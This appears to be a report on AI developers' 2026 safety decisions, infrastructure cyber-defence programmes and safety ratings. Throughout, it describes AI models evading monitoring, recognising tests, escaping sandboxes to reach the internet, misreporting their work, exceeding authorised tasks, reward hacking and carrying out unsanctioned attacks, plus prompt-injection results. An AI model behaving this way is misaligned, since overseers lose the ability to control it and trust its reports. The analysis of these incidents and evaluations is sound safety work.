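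In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and placed decoy targets nearby that they weren't supposed to touch. Without its commercial safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging only if Astra didn't recognise the decoys as a test. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the model as highly aware of being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

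Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this method gives less reliable warning with Astra than with its predecessor, even though Astra respected restrictions more often. OpenAI was therefore relying more on the model's good behaviour while one way of checking that behaviour had weakened.

Unlike the 2025 documents that came out after their models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on the day of release. It covers outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but OpenAI still decided for itself how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were good enough.

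The safeguards also make the product less convenient. OpenAI warns that its monitoring may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user can review the action and continue, but when a customer's own software calls the model, the task ends. An agent halfway through a week's maintenance plan could stop overnight with nobody there to restart it. OpenAI accepted this even though it risked annoying the customers who use agents most.

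On 27 August, in the weeks between the warning and Astra's release, Anthropic introduced the Model Hardware Standard, although some of its own high-risk training was still on hold. A pause in training doesn't have to slow down an industrial product built on existing models.

### The September pause and its end

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a second time after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. Hindustan Times reports that monitoring caught the incident quickly but that the model still ran for about two and a half hours.

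That is longer than OpenAI's August rules seem to allow. The target is an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false before they are expected to pause the work. The agent may have run for a while before it did anything suspicious, but the episode suggests that such rules can be hard to follow.

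During its pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they found ways out of their restricted environments and onto the internet. After fixing the weaknesses and cutting off internet access, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, about three weeks later.

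Outside evaluators have only partly confirmed the repairs. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

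Eleven days is a short time to rebuild security around systems that had escaped twice in about ten weeks. It might have been enough, since OpenAI had already done much of the work in August. But OpenAI both set the standard for restarting and decided when it had met that standard. At the time, it depended on investors' money, and a close rival was preparing to sell shares.

### A cancelled model and its cheaper replacement

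On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

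This is the strongest case of caution before harm in OpenAI's record. The company gave up a finished product because of its own test results, one day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally want to show something new. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* relays the Wall Street Journal's view that a major developer had rarely shelved a model on safety grounds. The summer's incidents had probably made OpenAI more alert to this behaviour and more worried about how another accident would look.

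Customers would also have noticed the fault. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is both dangerous and less useful, particularly to a company that wants to trust it with orders or repairs. If buyers reward caution, we would expect OpenAI to be most careful about faults like this one. We therefore can't infer from the decision whether OpenAI would have cancelled a model that endangered only people other than its customers.

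The day after cancelling the model, OpenAI released a different one, GPT-6.1 Sol, to its business and enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. According to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*, Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Sol costs $2 and $10. An agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $150 to run on Astra and $30 on Sol.

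GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI had planned to launch the model's predecessor in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than intended for a better Astra. If OpenAI lost 10% of its sales in that time, as assumed earlier for Anthropic, the wait cost it roughly $200 million to $500 million. The true figure is unknown, and GPT-6.1 Sol may have kept many customers from leaving.

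OpenAI's run rate was flat through October and November, as we would expect if the missing model had hurt sales. But OpenAI also cut prices that autumn. A customer that moved the example task from Astra to Sol would have to run it five times as often to spend the same amount.

### Did OpenAI lower its standard for GPT-6.2?

The replacement model tests OpenAI's caution more than the cancellation did. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that users could more easily trick the new models into helping with forbidden requests, and adjusted what the models refuse.

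OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which in one way reported its work less fully than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since GPT-6.2 could be much more honest than GPT-6.1 and still slightly less honest than GPT-6, and it may stay within its instructions more reliably. The comparisons that Mowshowitz quotes are with GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI relaxed that standard.

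Mowshowitz argues that as models get better at recognising tests, a newer model probably behaves worse than an older one with a similar score. He credits OpenAI with reporting the regressions plainly, though the company still sold the model. Such reporting distinguishes 2026 from 2025, when critics often had no document to examine.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch as part of a "heated battle" for business customers. The timing is another reason to suspect that OpenAI hurried its safety work, though a company might well choose such a week for publicity once a model was ready. To show that OpenAI hurried to meet the date,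 we would need to know when its testers finished and whether any of them objected.

Altman had already eased one source of pressure by ruling out a share sale in 2026, saying "this is a time to put safety and mission first", according to Hindustan Times. But OpenAI was still raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it needed to impress investors.

### What industrial customers did in the meantime

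If industrial customers punished developers for delaying releases, they might avoid one that had just held back a model. We can make a rough comparison using the agreements described earlier.

| Decision | Timing | Before or after harm | Industrial news in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | April to June | Before | SAP and Hitachi announce agreements with Anthropic |
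| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | July and August, with some work paused for longer | After | Anthropic introduces the Model Hardware Standard |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September | Before any known harm by Astra, but after the Hugging Face attack | The same |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September to 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it | Before | ADNOC signs with OpenAI, and Anthropic launches Claude for Manufacturing |

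ADNOC signed with OpenAI on 2 November, five weeks after OpenAI cancelled its best new model and two weeks before the replacement arrived. Hitachi and SAP chose Anthropic while its most powerful model was unavailable to most customers. Holding back a model didn't prevent a large industrial agreement, at least in these cases.

The customers may not have needed the newest model. ADNOC's agents will run on a platform that OpenAI's engineers fit to its data over months, and ADNOC could start with GPT-6 Astra and switch models later. Large companies also take a long time to negotiate, so ADNOC had probably decided before the cancellation. We also see only signed agreements, and a manufacturer that gave up waiting and went to a rival developer probably wouldn't announce it.

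The same dates are little evidence that industrial customers demanded caution. ADNOC signed its agreement after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into several organisations. Public accounts of the agreement mention no new condition about such incidents, though ADNOC may have asked for one in private. A buyer in its position would have good reason to ask how quickly OpenAI would tell it if an agent entered its systems without permission, given how long Australia waited to hear about the incident involving its health portal.

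## Do programmes to defend critical infrastructure serve safety, sales or both?

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their models' strongest hacking abilities from the general public for part of 2026 but gave selected defenders access. By autumn, both were offering this access to the organisations that protect power grids and water systems. These programmes serve both safety and sales, because they help defenders find dangerous flaws before criminals do and introduce the developers to utilities and equipment makers that may later become paying customers. Most of the evidence below concerns critical infrastructure, though the hacking tests and the repairs to open-source software are more general.

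### How the same ability helps attackers and defenders

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers didn't intend, such as logging in without a password. A defender who finds one writes a patch to fix it, while an attacker writes an exploit to break in through it. Both have to find the flaw first, and the questions they ask a model can look identical. When they do, the AI developer has to consider who is asking.

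The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

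AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, part of that improvement could be luck. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on operational technology, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

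Both simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, no one defends the network, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But a small water utility with no security staff may resemble the simulations more closely than a bank does.

Defenders benefit from early access only until attackers get similar models. In July, AISI found that two leading models that anyone can download were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, downloadable models would match it between August and November 2026. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

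OpenAI caught up sooner, with GPT-5.5 completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) use similar comparisons to argue that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos's abilities. They have a point that Mythos was less unusual than claimed, but a second model with the same abilities increases the danger.

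### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its infrastructure programme

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, for defensive work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model*, the first partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) also lists Google among the first partners, so Anthropic shared its restricted model with one of its main competitors.

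In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including some in power and water. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say there how many had been fixed, and it described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck.

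Since 21 August, Anthropic has let business customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without giving them direct access to the model. The scans run through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that the scans cost the same per token as other use. This arrangement seems a sensible safeguard, and it also lets Anthropic sell use of a restricted model to ordinary companies.

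Through the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October, Anthropic provides models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to companies that already protect infrastructure. These companies then look for and fix flaws in their customers' systems. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists eleven founding partners: four consultancies (PwC, Deloitte, Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton), five security companies (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber) and two makers of industrial equipment (Rockwell Automation and Hitachi).

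Reports differ on whether partners have to pay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's defensive programmes as free, while Sabin says Anthropic hasn't specified whether partners get free access or who pays for the computing. Sabin's account is safer to rely on because it concerns this programme specifically.

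Project Glasswing is too new to have results, although Anthropic says several partners already use Claude to fix flaws. In its launch post, Anthropic (2026) admits that the programme hasn't yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", an admission that a company interested only in publicity would probably have left out.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's tools

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has had two levels since August. Daybreak Blue provides general models for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary safeguards could block such legitimate work, and Blue removes those blocks, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, expands Daybreak initiative with 2 new tiers*. Daybreak Red provides models trained for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can develop exploits to test whether a flaw is real. Red users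 face additional verification and oversight.

Some organisations use Daybreak through a security company, which keeps control of the model and gives them only the results. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists identity checks, agreed limits on what to test, logging, monitoring and human oversight as possible safeguards, "depending on the work". A utility would have to ask which of these apply to its case.

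On 3 September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to organisations with few resources, including water systems and electric grid operators. The $1 billion is about 5% of what OpenAI would earn in six months at its third-quarter rate. If OpenAI values the access at its normal prices, the programme probably costs it less than $1 billion, because it pays only for the computing and staff.

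OpenAI has published more about repairs than Anthropic has, but for open-source software, not industrial equipment. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 possible flaws in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which the projects' maintainers accepted 458 (69%). That is only about one accepted patch for every four possible flaws. Some of the other possible flaws may be false alarms or still waiting for review.

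Google's efforts focus more on software than on utilities. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model, free to selected organisations for research. In October that year, Google DeepMind said its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and that researchers had reviewed each one before it was submitted. Neither was a programme specifically for critical infrastructure, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's are.

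| Programme | Who gets access | What they get | Price | Controls | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations that meet security requirements | Anthropic's Mythos models | Up to $100 million in credits at launch | Defensive use only | More than 10,000 serious flaws found |
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos 5 scans of their own code | Standard token rates | No direct use of Mythos 5; a person approves patches | None at launch |
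| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Eleven founding partners | Frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research | Not specified | Not specified | None at launch |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General models with fewer blocks | Subsidised for organisations with few resources | Identity checks, logging and monitoring, depending on the work | 458 open-source patches accepted, across Daybreak |
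| Daybreak Red | Approved defenders who pass extra checks | Specialised security models | As for Blue | As for Blue, with closer oversight | As for Blue |

### Why finding a flaw doesn't repair a plant

Plants run their controllers and industrial networks for decades, and operators often can't switch them off to install a patch. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic signs CrowdStrike, Hitachi and 9 more to defend power and water* that known flaws can therefore stay open for years. Even when a plant can stop, its engineers have to put the patch through change control first. Sabin says it is unclear how Anthropic's partners will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities.

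Suppose a plant stops for maintenance every four years and can install patches only then, so a new patch waits two years on average. If a model cuts the time needed to find a flaw and write the patch from 60 days to 5, the total time to install a fix falls from about 790 days to 735, a reduction of 7%. More frequent maintenance would help this plant far more than a better model.

Finding flaws faster could leave such a plant more exposed. When a manufacturer publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Mynavi News (2026), in its coverage of Hitachi's role in the programme, reports that AI has greatly shortened the time between disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack. A plant that can't install the patch needs another defence in the meantime, such as blocking the network traffic that could reach the flaw.

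Some repairs, such as changing a setting or closing a remote connection, are easier because they presumably don't require a shutdown. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It says teams used this support to check code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running, but it doesn't say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

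Utilities can also protect old equipment by securing the office computers through which an attacker might reach it. AISI recommends basic measures such as regular updates and strict control of who can log in. These measures don't require a frontier model, although a model could help a small team decide what to fix first.

A model used to defend infrastructure could itself take actions that its operator hasn't authorised. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other organisations install. A water company would be safer if it gave the model a copy of its code instead of connecting it to the pumps.

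### What the developers gain

*Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, an article on the trade site ERP Today, calls Glasswing Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat", meaning that it makes customers harder for rivals to win. The commercial links are clear in Hitachi's case. Hitachi buys Claude for its own staff, builds it into products and has used Mythos Preview to secure its infrastructure software. According to Mynavi News, Hitachi will also use what it learns in Anthropic's defence programme to improve HMAX Cyber, a security service it has sold since September. If HMAX Cyber sells well and runs on Claude, Anthropic will profit too.

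ADNOC's agreement with OpenAI also combines protection with a commercial sale. Entrepreneur Middle East reports that the agreement will support cybersecurity improvements through Daybreak Blue, but the companies have published no price, conditions or list of systems covered. ADNOC is too wealthy to be an obvious candidate for OpenAI's subsidy. Daybreak Blue looks more like part of a large package, though ADNOC does need protection from hackers.

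The $1 billion subsidy is better evidence that OpenAI wants to protect people as well as win business. Small water utilities have little to spend, so a company looking only for profitable customers would probably start elsewhere. But free help can also lead to paid work, because a utility that spends six months building its security routines around Daybreak may find it easier to start paying in March 2027 than to switch to another model.

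Security companies can reduce this dependence by offering more than one developer's models. Accenture, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and PwC appear in both Anthropic's programme and the list of Daybreak partners that OpenAI published in August. The more specialised industrial companies in Anthropic's programme, such as Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation, weren't on OpenAI's list, so a utility that relies on one of them might have less choice.

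Depending on one developer is risky even if its model works well. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the head of Dragos said he would keep using Anthropic's products unless the government formally told him to stop, according to Bloomberg's *Dragos CEO Says He Won't Drop Anthropic Without a Formal Order* (2026). The June export order, which covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, was more disruptive. A security team that relied on Mythos 5 would have needed a substitute for more than two weeks.

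### Who decides which defenders qualify

Anthropic and OpenAI each judge how dangerous their own models are and decide what the public version refuses to do and who may use the less restricted one. They also sell access to some of those who qualify. This creates a conflict of interest, because stricter filters on the public model make approved access more valuable. Both companies have good security reasons for filters, and neither is known to have tightened one for commercial gain. An outsider would find it hard to check whether they had, since Anthropic named leading launch partners of Glasswing but won't list the organisations that joined in June.

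The filters can hurt defenders who haven't been approved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the people responding couldn't use frontier models to help them. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio mentions this in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* and says Daybreak Blue fixes the gap. It does so only for organisations that OpenAI has approved, and a utility under attack has no time to apply.

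Scanning tools like Claude Security reduce this problem because a developer can safely offer them to more people than it could trust with the model itself. Anthropic also says it is expanding access to Mythos in collaboration with the US government, which gives the expansion some outside supervision. A utility in another country may find US supervision less reassuring, particularly after the June order.

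### Which utilities are left out

Glasswing favours organisations whose software many others use. For most of the members that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's water company would affect far fewer, but the company could benefit if the maker of its equipment joined and repaired a shared flaw.

Membership also depends on where an organisation is based. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* cites a Financial Times list of 14 countries in the June expansion, but Anthropic wouldn't confirm the list. India is the only developing country on it, and none of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America. OpenAI is starting its subsidy in the United States and plans to extend it to partner countries.

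American utilities have more options. SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* reports that smaller public bodies can apply for up to $100,000 each in credits, which can be spent on Anthropic's publicly available models but not on Mythos Preview. If each received the full $100,000, the programme's $15 million would cover 150 of them. By October, Anthropic had offered models and technical support to more than half of US states, but it didn't say in its announcement how many local utilities this had reached.

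Utilities may need skilled staff as well as money for software. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that many operators need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems. OpenAI is trying to address this with a pilot that trains state and local defenders, including people at water utilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the pilot will last six months, which is a short time to train someone to judge whether a software patch might stop a pump.

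Utilities with equipment that nobody maintains any more may be the hardest to help. Claude Security scans only code that the customer owns, and a utility that buys a controller doesn't usually own the code inside it. If Rockwell Automation or Hitachi made the controller, the manufacturer can look for flaws and issue a patch. If the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting the product, the utility may learn of a flaw it can't repair and have to isolate or replace the controller.

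## How do safety practices compare between rival developers?

Independent reviewers, who mostly grade published documents, rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second on safety practices but give neither a high mark. Researchers who test the models directly find that the ranking changes depending on the danger being tested. None of them studied a model in use at a factory or utility, so their findings are about developers in general.

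### Overall grades

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, under 37 headings such as tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and military use. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, each deciding how to weight the headings. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to give an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The December scores in the table come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

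| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, seven scored lower in July and only Meta improved. Some of the decline may come from stricter criteria, because the institute had added headings on serious incidents and military use. Small changes, such as OpenAI's loss of 0.03 points, mean little in any case. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

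xAI's fall is harder to dismiss. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others, including minors, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time.

None of the three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute attributes their marks largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. In December, it credited China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents with giving Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones in some areas. Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU, which leads in regulating AI.

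The main weakness of the index is that the institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, and only five of the nine answered its survey. Two of the headings also have little to do with how carefully a company works. Companies get credit under one for answering the survey, and under the other for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could test its models thoroughly and still disagree with that call.

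The July edition also does not cover the summer's incidents, which became public only after the institute stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI ranked first in the risk assessment domain in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The reviewers found that developers rarely examined the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said it had completed them only "after some period of broad internal use". None of the nine developers had run a controlled trial of how much the model under review could help people cause harm.

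### How the weights change the order

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, looks only at safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. Low scores are unsurprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company could reach 51% by copying the best existing passage for each criterion.

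Those scores hardly differ from SaferAI's earlier ratings in 2025. None of the five best-known developers' scores changed by more than two points. Anthropic's score applies to its policy before the February 2026 rewrite. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

Anthropic's one-point lead depends on counting four areas equally. If risk analysis, which includes setting measurable thresholds, counts twice as much as each of the others, OpenAI comes first.

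| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 21% | 28% |
| Safeguards | 41% | 38% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% |
| **Average with equal weights** | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| **Average with analysis counted twice** | 31.6% | 32.2% |

OpenAI's second average is (32 + 28 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 5. Anthropic leads under equal weights mainly because of governance, where it alone documents a position similar to an executive risk officer. OpenAI is ahead on working out what could go wrong and when to act. A buyer could reasonably give more weight to either of these strengths, so a one-point lead is not a reason to choose one supplier over the other.

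A developer's ranking depends even more on what the graders count. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but Google is well ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index. Meta's framework describes dangerous scenarios in more detail, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also gives credit for research and testing, where Google does better.

G42, the Abu Dhabi group that will host ADNOC's agents, placed third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They also acknowledge that, in general, they check whether a framework contains a promise, not whether the promise is good. A company could earn marks for a clear threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model.

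### Which promises developers kept

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies that kept the promise they made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. They also named six that made the promise but hadn't kept it, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. Bengio and colleagues describe the 12 frameworks that companies published or updated in 2025 as an expansion of the industry's commitments, but the number of frameworks is a poor guide to their content. The Canadian developer Cohere kept its promise with a framework that Stelling and colleagues scored at 8%.

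It is much harder to check whether developers kept their more important promise, which was to not release models with intolerable risks. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of the frameworks use words such as "severe" with no way to measure severity, so an outsider can't tell when a developer has exceeded its own limit.

xAI's conduct in 2025 shows how a developer can avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4, which it released in July, exceeded the ones for hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. A study that compared Grok 4 only with the final text would find no broken threshold. It would still find one broken promise, because xAI had committed to sharing its test results and released Grok 4 without a model card.

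### Why scores and conduct can move apart

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions of the AI Safety Index, even though the company withdrew its promise to pause in the same period. One reviewer said the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel credited the policy's detailed thresholds, named risk officer and outside reviews. Meta's grade rose from D+ to C-, although the reviewers thought it had also weakened its promise to pause. A longer and more precise document can earn a better grade even if it requires less of the company when it decides whether to release a model.

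A developer can raise its safety score by rewording or publishing a policy, without changing how it works. SaferAI gives fewer marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", so a developer could gain points by changing the wording even while it shortened its tests. *AI Safety Policies*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compared companies' answers to an early request from the British government. It gave Google DeepMind 75%, mainly because the company hadn't yet published a policy on scaling up its models responsibly. Publishing one would presumably have raised the score, even if its engineers' work stayed the same.

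In August 2026, OpenAI paused training and extended its monitoring at considerable cost, while its old framework was still in force. A reviewer who read only that framework would have given the company the same score as before.

A developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes them can also score lower than one that doesn't look, because reviewers have more to criticise. For example, OpenAI's disclosure about the timing of its outside tests drew criticism, while reviewers had no dates to assess for companies that disclosed nothing on the subject.

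### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they made public. These cover the data and computing behind a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to its 2023 level.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any of the three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though both release their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model. Published weights let a factory run the model on its own computers, but they don't show what data the developer used or which risks it tested for.

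Wan and colleagues changed the list of indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy, so part of the fall in transparency scores reflects a stricter test. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) makes the same point. But companies also became less cooperative. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. Some also stopped disclosing facts they had previously published, such as the energy needed to train a model.

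The main weakness of this index as a guide to safety is that it measures disclosure. A company gets a point for revealing how much water it used in training and another for revealing its risk thresholds. IBM came first and had signed the Seoul commitments, yet it isn't among the 12 companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI scored.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. The range of scores, from 14 to 95, supports this. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. The biggest competitors would then share an incentive, so the results don't rule out an effect of competition.

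### Tests of the models themselves

Another way to compare developers is to test their models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI reported that Claude models often declined to answer when uncertain, whereas its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The exchange showed that close rivals could cooperate on testing. But each company chose its own tests and had an interest in the outcome, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

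A more independent comparison began in December 2026, when the safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker. It covers 17 sets of tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One set measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's Claude models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The set has only 25 scenarios, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may not mean much, but the gap between those two and the other developers is too large to ignore.

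The order was different for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for a version of Nemotron, the family of open models from Nvidia that Siemens uses in its chip-design tools. In a plant, a false instruction hidden in a supplier's manual could change what a maintenance agent recommends.

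Open models generally did worse than closed ones. A company that runs an open model itself has no developer watching for misuse, so it depends more on what the model does by default. It could add its own filters, but the figures don't show how well an open model would perform with them.

GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating in tests that OpenAI didn't run eases some doubts about its release, unless the model recognised that it was being tested. Gray Swan says it funds the public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has some ties to the companies it tests. It developed 12 new sets of tests with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, which would require customers to look at the results before they buy.

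### Do developers that sell to businesses score better?

Companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher on transparency. Wan and colleagues place IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon in this group, and the first three took the top three places out of 13. If business model were unrelated to the scores, three of these four would take the top three places only about one time in 70 (4 ÷ 286).

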